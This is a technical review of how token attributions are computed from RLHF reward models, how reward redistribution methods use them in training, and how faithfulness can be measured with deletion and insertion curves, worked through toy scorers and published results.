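# Faithfulness metrics for token attributions of reward models

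## What a reward model scores and what a token attribution claims

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a raw language model into an assistant. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and further training pushes a second model, the policy, towards responses that score well. A token attribution divides the score among the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lists each token's contribution.

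Researchers in explainable AI test token attributions for faithfulness, that is, how well they reflect what the score depends on. People who compute attributions for reward models often want to know where the response goes wrong. Whether a faithful attribution shows this depends in part on what the score measures, though it is easy to assume that it does.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical way to train a reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking supplied one comparison, so a ranking of nine gave 36. The team then removed a language model's output layer and trained the model to return a single number. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human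 Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes this layer as r = w·h + b, where h is the internal state and w and b are learned in training. Earlier tokens affect the score only through what the network carries forward to the last position. The model computes no separate score for each token, so dividing the score among tokens requires a further calculation. Process reward models score each step of a response, but a single step can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, so each step's score still has to be divided among them.

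The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the labelers' choices. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the labeler chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. When the scores differ by 2, the pair's loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores higher and 2.13 if the rejected one does.

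This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change the loss, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such a c(x) have the same optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective. Developers who want a zero have to choose one. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its scores so that sample answers written by labelers averaged 0. A score of −3 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a response is bad, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

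The linear layer sets no upper or lower limit on the score. Within one Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that one is preferred to the other, but gap sizes are not comparable across models. Nadaf ran two public reward models on the same preference pairs, in four categories. The average gap between the better and the worse response was 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's output layer has 19 separate objectives instead of a single score, which may account for much of the difference. Both models still ordered about 94% of a set of simple check pairs correctly. A score drop of 0.05 would therefore be negligible on Skywork-Reward but as large as a typical preference gap on ArmoRM.

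Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, point out that explanation methods usually need an interpretable output, but a reward score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. They therefore explained only comparisons, by rewriting one of two responses and checking whether the preference flipped. An attribution for a single response has no second response to compare against, so it needs another point of comparison.

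### Four sentences and two scorers

In an example small enough to check by hand, a prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and whether altitude matters. Two toy reward models score a response made up of four units, which stand in for tokens. One unit gives the wrong boiling point (the correct figure is 100 °C).

| Unit | Text | Error-blind scorer | Error-aware scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
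| A | "Good question." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level." (false) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| C | A correct sentence on altitude and air pressure | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | "Hope that helps." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole response | | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Both scorers add up the contributions of whatever units are present and give the empty response 0. The totals of 4.0 and 1.0 come from different models with no common scale, so only scores from the same scorer can be meaningfully compared. Without B, the false sentence, the response scores 3.0 under either scorer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the error-blind scorer therefore predicts that a labeler would prefer the version with B 73% of the time (a gap of 1.0), while the error-aware scorer predicts 12% (a gap of −2.0).

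Real reward models do not add up sentences like this, because a sentence's effect on the score depends on the sentences around it. Additive scorers are useful because their correct attribution is indisputable, so when a test gives an odd result, the problem is with the test or with what someone hoped to learn from it.

Ordinary training data could produce the error-blind scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as in "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level." According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a preference for certain formats and no sensitivity to subtle falsehood. Instructions to labelers can have a similar effect. When criteria conflicted, the InstructGPT team prioritized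 helpfulness in the training labels, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in its final evaluations. Its labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number determines preferences and that who does the labeling doesn't matter, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that practice often violates such assumptions.

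### What the entries add up to

For the error-blind scorer the correct attribution is 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, which sums to the score of 4.0. Strictly, it sums to 4.0 minus 0, the score of the whole response minus the score of the empty one, and it is easy to forget the second term. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes the rule an axiom under the name of completeness. For a reward model it reads

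φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀),

where φᵢ is the attribution of token i and y₀ is a baseline, an input that represents the absence of content. A positive entry means that the token raised the score relative to the baseline, a negative entry that it lowered it.

Adding c(x) to every score changes both terms on the right by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the entries unchanged. An attribution can therefore properly divide only the difference between two scores, not a single score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* allows the baseline to be ignored when the model's output for it is close to zero, as with a black image and an image classifier. This exception doesn't apply to a reward model, because the zero point of its scores is only a convention.

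The baseline needs a score too, but an empty response, or one with parts missing, is unlikely to resemble anything labelers compared, so its score is an extrapolation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proves that only one additive attribution satisfies three reasonable-looking requirements, one of which is in effect completeness. But the proof assumes a rule for scoring inputs with parts missing, so it doesn't settle which rule to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, stresses that this choice has its own consequences. The toy scorers avoid this problem because their definitions include the rule.

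### Faithful, plausible, or pointing at the error

Later work cites Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A token attribution is in effect a heat map over the words of a text. They treat such a heat map as a claim about which parts of the text matter more to the model than others, which one can test by erasing those parts and observing the output.

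An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Benchmarks now measure the two properties separately. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language tasks with human-marked evidence, measures plausibility by the overlap between the passages a model picks out and those people marked. Its faithfulness metrics are based on how the model's output changes when passages are removed.

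Another property, error localization, is how well an attribution picks out the tokens where the response is wrong, as judged by labels made independently of the reward model. In the example, an attribution locates the error if it gives B the lowest entry. Even when people supply these labels, error localization differs from plausibility, which depends on a person's view of the explanation. The labels in the example depend on the boiling point of water, which can be measured with a thermometer.

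Faithfulness also does not include error localization. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand", which does not depend on how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and advise against using human-provided correct answers in faithfulness tests at all, since one should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. This is sound advice for testing explanations, but a faithfulness test that follows it does not use the information needed to tell whether B is false.

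A faithful attribution ranks B lowest for the error-aware scorer, at −2.0, and second highest for the error-blind scorer, at 1.0. A reader who knows the boiling point of water would find the second ranking implausible and might reject it as a failure of the attribution method, even though it is correct for that scorer. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's mistakes from the highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

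### When the attribution becomes a training signal

Treating these properties as the same would confuse a developer who only inspects attributions. The mistake is more serious in reward redistribution, because the attribution helps determine which tokens a policy learns to repeat or avoid.

Redistribution is meant to address the very coarse feedback in standard RLHF. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, so a low score for a long response does not show the policy which part to change. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query that is correct except for one selected column. Under a method that gives all tokens the same credit, other rewards outweighed the penalty for the mistake, and training encouraged the entire query, including the wrong column.

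Token attributions might improve credit assignment. In the simplest scheme, each unit receives its own attribution as its reward. Although the attributions are exact for both scorers, training on the error-aware scorer would discourage B with a reward of −2.0, while training on the error-blind scorer would encourage it with a reward of 1.0.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the final score among tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token feeds into the last position. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a step's score would change if a padding token replaced a given token. The paper describes the result as penalizing the "culprit" tokens of a wrong step most heavily, which equates influence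 on the score with responsibility for the error.

Both rules give every token the same sign as the score they divide, because attention weights are never negative and Wu and colleagues use only the size of each token's influence. Suppose the whole response is one step and the error-aware scorer supplies the reward of 1.0. The influences of A, B, C and D have sizes 0.5, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5, so B and C each account for 40% of the total. With the default settings of Wu and colleagues, A and D receive 1.05 and B and C receive 1.2. B, the false sentence, ties for the highest reward, although the scorer penalizes it and the attribution records the penalty exactly. A process reward model that scored B as a separate step could avoid this by giving it a negative reward, but the same problem can occur between tokens within a step. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs, under which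 B would receive 0.8. It trained worse, and they suggest this may be because the positive and negative terms within a step do not balance.

Dividing a raw score among tokens also makes the attributions depend on the score's arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 5 from every score the error-blind scorer gives on this prompt leaves all its predicted preferences unchanged, but the response now scores −1.0. If tokens receive shares in proportion to attention, every share changes from a reward to a penalty, unless a later normalization removes the shift.

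Chan and colleagues have a reply to such worries. They prove that a policy that is optimal for their redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one, so redistribution can speed up learning without changing its goal. The proof would work equally well with weights other than attention, so it gives no evidence that attention finds the right tokens. It also concerns a policy that has reached the optimum, while actual training stops short of it. And the goal is still to maximize the reward model's score, even where that score is wrong. Under the error-blind scorer, a response that keeps the sentence about 90 °C scores 1.0 more than the same response without it, however the credit is divided among its tokens.

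## How token attributions are taken from reward models and how their authors test them

Six reward redistribution methods published between 2024 and 2026 take token attributions from attention weights, the scores of incomplete responses, or gradients. A token's credit means different things in different methods, and in some it cannot be negative when the response as a whole scores well. The methods' authors mostly judge the attributions by training a policy on them and measuring how good the policy becomes.

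### Attention weights

Attention Based Credit, the method of Chan and colleagues, costs almost nothing to compute, because the reward model calculates attention weights anyway. They take the weights with which the last position draws on each token in the network's final layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights αᵢ of the response's tokens sum to 1. Token i then receives

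creditᵢ = αᵢ · r(x, y).

A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the score is spread this way. The rest goes to the final token as usual.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all credit has the same sign as the score, so the method treats good and bad parts of a response alike if the model attends to both. They point out in partial defense that a mixed response should score near zero, which keeps the misplaced credit small. But this works only if a score of zero means neutral quality, and the zero point of a reward model's scores is set by convention.

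Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object that the final layer is a poor source of attributions because much of the processing that determines the score happens in earlier layers. By the final layer, the state at a full stop may already carry information about the whole sentence before it. In their example, a film review, attention gives a large share of the credit to the closing full stop and almost none to the important words near the beginning.

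### Scores of incomplete responses

A reward model that reads from left to right produces an internal state at every token, although it normally converts only the last one into a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the model's output layer to all of these states. This gives a score for every prefix of the response in a single pass, and each token receives the change in score that it brings:

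creditₜ = r(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The credits satisfy completeness, with the prompt alone as the baseline, because the intermediate scores cancel when the credits are added up. The arbitrary zero point therefore does not affect the credits. Credit is negative wherever the running score falls, so the method returns the exact attribution for the error-aware scorer, with −2.0 for the false sentence.

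Real reward models make this harder, since they have to extrapolate to score half a sentence. A token's credit also depends only on the text up to that token. In "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level", a reward model might not lower its score until "sea level", since water does boil at 90 °C on a high enough mountain. The penalty would then fall on "sea level" rather than on the wrong number.

Cao and colleagues avoid this dependence on reading order by using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They treat the N units of a response as players and define v(S) as the reward model's score when only the units in the set S are present, with blank spaces in place of the others. The credit of unit i is

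φᵢ = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In words, one imagines adding the units to an empty response in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when unit i arrives.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example in which the response "I like apples" scores 2.1. On their own, "I", "like" and "apples" score 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. The pairs "I like", "I … apples" and "like apples" score 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7. The attribution for "I" is the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which the three tokens can be added. It adds 0.3 when it comes first (a third of the orders), 0.4 when it comes second after "like" (a sixth), 0.1 when it comes second after "apples" (a sixth), and 0.4 when it comes last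 (a third), which averages to 0.32. The same scores also yield two other attributions.

| Token | Average over all orders (Shapley) | Added in reading order | Removed from the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| like | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| apples | 1.17 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The three columns differ because the tokens interact, and only the first two satisfy completeness. The second corresponds to the prefix method of Li and colleagues if missing tokens at the end don't affect the score. All three describe the same model correctly, so calling an attribution faithful requires specifying the input change whose effect it predicts.

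Exact Shapley values require the score of every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional unit. Cao and colleagues therefore group tokens into phrases or whole sentences for longer responses, and use Owen values, which are calculated for each unit by adding or removing the other groups only as whole blocks. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of N. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and describe them as identical to Shapley values, but the two differ in general, and Cao and colleagues rightly call Owen values an approximation.

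Shapley credit can be negative. In the film review, "disturbing to sit through" receives negative credit and "moving" receives +4.0. However, Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty response to 0, regardless of the score the reward model would give it. If the model would score a blank response b, this adds b/N to every unit's credit, because each unit comes first in one out of every N orders, and its contribution is then measured from 0 instead of b. Suppose a developer again subtracts 5 from every score of the error-blind scorer, so that the blank response scores −5 and the full one −1. The credits of A, B, C and D change from 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5 to −0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.75. Their ranking stays the same, but three units that raised the score now have negative credit.

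Koo and colleagues use two standard explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. Both score many versions of the response with some tokens masked and fit a simple linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. The coefficient φᵢ is the token's attribution. SHAP weights the masked versions so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values, while LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original.

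These coefficients can be negative, but Koo and colleagues then pass them through a softmax, which converts them into positive shares that sum to 1, and multiply each share by the score:

creditᵢ = r(x, y) · exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ).

For the error-aware scorer, whose score is 1.0, C receives 0.68 and the false sentence B receives 0.01. The order is sensible, although B's credit is no longer negative. If the developer subtracts 5 from every score, the coefficients and shares stay the same, but the score becomes −4.0. C then receives −2.7 and B −0.05, so the correct sentence gets the heaviest penalty and the false one the lightest. A softmax thus keeps the ranking of the tokens when the score is positive and reverses it when the score is negative.

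### Gradients

Using gradients avoids rescoring many altered responses. A network represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and one backward pass computes how a small change in any embedding would affect the output.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply this to a language model acting as a judge. The judge reads a prompt, a response and a criterion, and answers whether the response meets the criterion. If it does, the response earns the criterion's weight w as a reward. Zhang and colleagues compute, for each token,

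bₜ = eₜ · ∇ log p(verdict),

where eₜ is the token's embedding and the gradient is taken with respect to it. They then divide w among the tokens by a softmax of the bₜ. Their justification is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the output by a straight line. The sum of the bₜ estimates how much the log-probability of the verdict would change if all embeddings shrank to zero. This is a long way to extend a straight line, since the embeddings of a real response are nowhere near zero.

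A token receives credit only for criteria that the judge considers met. If a response fails a criterion such as "gives the correct boiling point", no token receives a penalty. Negative credit comes only from criteria that describe a fault and carry a negative weight. For these, the softmax correctly gives the largest penalty to the tokens that most support the verdict "this fault is present". To penalize the sentence about 90 °C, someone would have to write a criterion that covers the error, and the judge would have to recognize it.

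For Wu and colleagues, a token's influence is the change in its step's score when a null token, by default the padding token, replaces it. This is the quantity in the last column of the "I like apples" table. Computing it exactly takes one pass per token, so they estimate it for all tokens at once:

Iᵢ = r(E) − r(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀) ≈ ∇r · (eᵢ − e₀),

where E is the sequence of embeddings, e₀ is the embedding of the null token, and the gradient is with respect to eᵢ. They do not report how close the estimate comes to the exact value.

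The influence Iᵢ has a sign, but their method, P2T (process-to-token), discards it. If R is the score of a step, token i receives

Rᵢ = R · (1 + η · |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|), with η = 0.5 by default.

All tokens in a step judged wrong (R < 0) therefore receive a penalty, and the most influential token receives the heaviest one, even if it raised the score. Suppose the developer subtracts 2 from the scores of the error-aware scorer, so that the whole response, treated as one step, scores −1.0. The influences of A, B, C and D are still 0.5, −2.0, 2.0 and 0.5. A and D receive −1.05, and B and C both receive −1.2, although C is the correct sentence on altitude and the step would have scored −3.0 without it. If C had raised the score slightly more, it alone would have received the heaviest penalty. The signed variant would give B −1.2 and C −0.8.

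The formula also limits how much the attribution can change each token's reward. The shares sum to 1, so redistribution adds a total of 0.5R to a step of any length. In a step of 100 tokens, the average token receives 0.5% more than R. The attribution can make a noticeable difference only where a few tokens have most of the influence.

### Results from training policies

Chan et al., Cao et al., Koo et al., Zhang et al. and Wu et al. report no deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores, even in their appendices, and neither does the main text of Li et al. Koo et al. use the term "faithfulness property" to mean that the linear model g approximates the reward model's scores on masked text, but they give no number for how well it fits. The main evidence in all six papers comes from policies trained on the redistributed rewards.

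Two of the papers include a useful comparison in which every token receives an equal share of the score. This provides a reward at every token but no information about which tokens matter. Both papers test it on the same three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering users' requests. "Sparse" refers to the ordinary reward at the final token.

| Task | Source | Sparse | Uniform | Authors' own method |
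|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Dialogue | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, the uniform spread, which involves no localization, scores higher than the sparse reward on film reviews (7.73 to 6.86) but lower on dialogue. Chan and colleagues found the opposite on both tasks, although Cao and colleagues reused their code for them. One difference is that Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over training, while Cao and colleagues measured it on test prompts afterwards. The ranking of two simple baselines evidently depends on such details, so small differences between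 attribution methods are hard to interpret.

Shapley credit beats the uniform spread by between 1.1 and 2.7 points, so the way it distributes the score seems to help. Language models acting as judges partly agree, preferring summaries from Shapley-trained models to those from sparse-reward training 61.2% of the time, and dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. But the benefit may not depend on crediting individual tokens. Cao and colleagues compared credit for single tokens with credit for whole phrases on summaries, in one run each, and the two reached similar rewards. The phrase version took 7 GPU hours per thousand training steps instead of 48.

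Li and colleagues obtained large gains with prefix differences. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, a policy based on LLaMA-7B and trained with prefix differences reached an average reward of 3.48, compared with 1.46 when trained with the sparse reward and −0.43 with attention. They suggest that attention did badly because it fails to capture the reward model's true credits. However, Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both found that attention beat the sparse reward on dialogue. Attention might be more faithful in one reward model than in another, or the training setups might account for the difference, and we can't tell which from the rewards of the trained policies.

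Outside judges also do not always prefer the policy with the higher reward. On summaries with LLaMA3-8B, prefix differences raised the average reward from 1.88 to 1.99, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model fell from 79.0% to 78.5%. Koo and colleagues report a similar conflict. On a dialogue dataset focused on helpfulness, training with SHAP and LIME gave rewards of 5.91 and 5.86, slightly below the 5.94 from training with the sparse reward, but their win rates against the starting model were about 54%, compared with 48.7% for the sparse reward. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, training with SHAP gave a higher reward than training with the sparse reward (4.46 vs. 4.35) but a lower win rate (53.8% vs. 57.6%).

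Koo and colleagues then searched for the best mixture of attributions. In 25 short training trials, an optimizer adjusted the weights of SHAP, LIME, attention and the sparse reward to maximize the reward on held-out prompts. SHAP and LIME together scored highest, with 6.58 on the helpfulness data and 4.51 on UltraFeedback. Adding attention lowered the scores to 5.74 and 4.44. The optimizer could have avoided this drop by setting the weight of attention to zero, and Koo and colleagues suspect that 25 trials were too few. The scores therefore depend on how well the search worked as well as on the attributions.

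In the example they present, almost all the mixtures still put substantial credit on the final token. They say this is because reward models are trained to produce a score there. This attribution could well be faithful, since the model computes its score from the state at that position, but it would not help someone find the sentence that is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared attribution rules that all give a reward at every token. Using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the product of gradient and embedding with the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient alone.

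| Reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient size (L1) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size (L2) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

In their table for this comparison, the sparse-reward row repeats the untrained policy's scores, which makes all three gradient rules look far better than the baseline. The figures above come from their main results. Compared with the correct sparse-reward scores, each of the two rules based on gradient size does better on two benchmarks and worse on two. The product of gradient and embedding beats the sparse reward on all four benchmarks and beats both gradient-size rules on three. This comparison is some of the better evidence that the choice of attribution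 affects training.

A much stronger judge improved the results only slightly. The policy scored 44.5 on HealthBench when the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own responses, and 45.9 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. If the gains came mainly from locating faults precisely, the larger judge should have helped more, unless both judges locate faults about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also compare two answers to a traveler who asks which malaria medication to take. They credit their policy's answer with "high factual fidelity", but it states that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two malaria parasites it names, and later that chloroquine is effective against most strains of malaria. The baseline's answer contains the second statement word for word. One example proves little about the method, but it shows that a policy can improve on average scores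 and keep a questionable medical claim.

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.0% when the model was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Giving every token the score of its step raised accuracy to 50.6%, and redistributing that score within steps raised it to 53.8%. Only the last gain of 3.2 points depends on token attributions. Doubling or halving η changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

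| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No redistribution within steps | 50.6 |
| Redistribution by size of influence, padding token as null (default) | 53.8 |
| Redistribution with the sign kept | 52.6 |
| Average of all embeddings as null | 52.5 |
| Zero vector as null | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token as null | 50.3 |

The choice of null token alone changes accuracy by 3.5 points, more than the whole gain from redistribution. With the end-of-turn token, accuracy is slightly lower than without redistribution. Wu and colleagues explain that this token marks a response as complete and so affects the judgment they want to measure. The explanation is plausible and fits the general problem that replacing tokens can distort a score, but they offer it after seeing the results and do not test it separately. They also report only one accuracy for each variant and do not say how much it varies between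 training runs.

### Why better training is weak evidence

A good attribution could improve training by directing rewards to the right tokens. But training can also improve for other reasons, which would explain several of the results above at least as well.

Any method that spreads the reward over the response makes learning easier than a single reward at the end does, because the reward is denser. In the film-review task, Chan and colleagues forced the policy to write longer and longer texts. Training with the single final reward became increasingly unstable and often collapsed. Training stayed stable with all the spread-out rewards, including the uniform one, which they note adds no information.

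Li and colleagues directly tested how much the accuracy of the credits matters. They added random noise to the credit of every token except the last, and adjusted the last so that the total stayed the same. Even at the highest noise level, where the noise had the same standard deviation as the credits, the policy did better than with the sparse reward. Li and colleagues present this as a strength of their method, and for training it is one. But it also means that beating the sparse reward doesn't show that the original credits were right, because badly corrupted credits beat it too.

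Another reason is smoother optimization. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Chan, Cao, Li, Koo and their respective colleagues use, updates a policy according to each token's advantage, which is the difference between the total reward expected after choosing that token and the total expected before. Estimating the advantage requires a second network, which learns to predict the expected reward V(s) from the tokens so far, s. Chan and colleagues found that this network's error fell much faster with attention-based credit, and Koo and colleagues observed the same with SHAP and LIME.

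The proofs that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged help explain why it can work even with inaccurate attributions. Neither the proof by Chan and colleagues nor the one by Cao and colleagues depends on how the credit is divided. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that rewards of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is s with one more token and Φ is any function of the tokens so far, leave every advantage unchanged. With perfect estimates of V, an excellent Φ and an arbitrary one would therefore produce identical updates, so any benefit must come from making V easier to estimate.

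The same proof implies which Φ helps most. After the reward is added, the second network has to learn V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s), so it would have nothing left to learn if Φ(s) equaled V(s). The ideal credit for training is thus the change in the expected final score when a token appears, which can differ from the token's effect on the score of the finished response. Suppose that a policy usually answers well after opening with "Good question." and badly after other openings. The opening would deserve a lot of credit in training, but if deleting it from the finished response lowered the score by only 0.5, a faithful attribution would give it 0.5.

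The stronger proof covers only credit that depends on nothing after the token, as in the prefix method. Attention weights, Shapley values and gradients are computed from the complete response, so a late mistake can lower the credit of an earlier token. PPO evaluates each token using only the rewards from that token onwards, so its evaluation of the mistake leaves out the credit lost by the earlier token. The same policy still maximizes the total reward, but the updates may point in a somewhat different direction. This is another way the quality of training can depend on something other than the accuracy of the credits.

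The argument about V does not apply to Zhang and colleagues or Wu and colleagues, whose algorithms have no second network. But Zhang and colleagues evaluate each token by the sum of its own reward and all later ones, and compare this sum with the average over all positions in a group of responses. If a reward of 1 were spread evenly over 100 tokens, the first token would have a sum of 1.00 and the last a sum of 0.01, so early tokens would score higher whatever they contributed. The versions based on gradient size share this effect, so comparing the full method with them is fairer than comparing it with the sparse reward.

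The most informative comparisons hold density fixed: Shapley credit against the uniform spread, and gradient times embedding against gradient size. They suggest that some attributions carry information that a policy can use, but they do not show that this information accurately describes what the score depends on, still less that it marks errors. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on signs, the default version, which ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, trained a better policy than the signed one. Using training as the test of faithfulness would therefore favor the attribution that omits the direction of every token's effect.

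## Deletion and insertion curves on a reward score

A more direct test of an attribution is to remove the tokens it ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. A deletion curve plots the score as tokens are removed, from highest attribution to lowest. An insertion curve plots the score as tokens are added in the same order to an empty response. Researchers developed both curves for image classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities. A reward score has no natural zero and no upper limit, and removing a token can raise it, so the curves need adjusting and the areas under them are harder to interpret.

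### Origins in image classification

Pixel flipping, the forerunner of both curves, tests attributions for black-and-white images. It inverts pixels one after another, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and tracks the classifier's score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by replacing small square regions with random colors. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

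AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L,

where f is the classifier's score, x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after the replacement of its k highest-ranked regions. A large AOPC means that the score fell early. Samek and colleagues averaged it over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing 100 regions per image, or about 16% of the picture. On one dataset a ranking by gradient size did worse than a random order, so the test can expose a poor attribution.

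Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion under those names as an alternative to checking attributions against boxes that people had drawn around objects. They argue that if a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it, an attribution that highlights the road is correct about the classifier but scores worse when compared with a box around the car. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, and for insertion they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore its pixels in order. They take the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Both areas lie between 0 and 1 because the curves plot probabilities. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives this range with its formal definitions.

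### Adapting the curves to a reward score

Suppose that a response has N units, ranked from highest to lowest credit. Let s₀ be the score of the full response, sₖ the score without its top k units, and s_N the score of the empty response. Reward scores can be put on a common footing by subtracting the empty score and dividing by the difference between full and empty:

ŝₖ = (sₖ − s_N) / (s₀ − s_N).

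The normalized curve starts at 1 and ends at 0. Joining its points with straight lines gives the deletion area

D = (1/N) · (½ŝ₀ + ŝ₁ + … + ŝ_{N−1} + ½ŝ_N).

The insertion area uses the same formula but replaces ŝₖ with the normalized score of the top k units alone. AOPC carries the same information as the deletion area when both are computed by deleting units until the response is empty. For a single response that scores higher than the empty one, the attribution with the smallest deletion area also has the largest AOPC.

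Subtracting the empty score removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Without this step, subtracting 5 from every score would also lower every deletion area by 5. AOPC avoids the problem because it is computed from score differences.

The empty reference must come from the same removal rule as the rest of the curve. Suppose a developer replaces the removed units with blanks, and the error-blind scorer gives an all-blank response 0 but a response with no text at all −4. If the developer normalizes with −4 as the empty reference, the curve ends at 0.5 instead of 0, and the deletion area of the correct attribution rises from 0.34 to 0.67, even though the ranking and the raw scores on the curve are unchanged.

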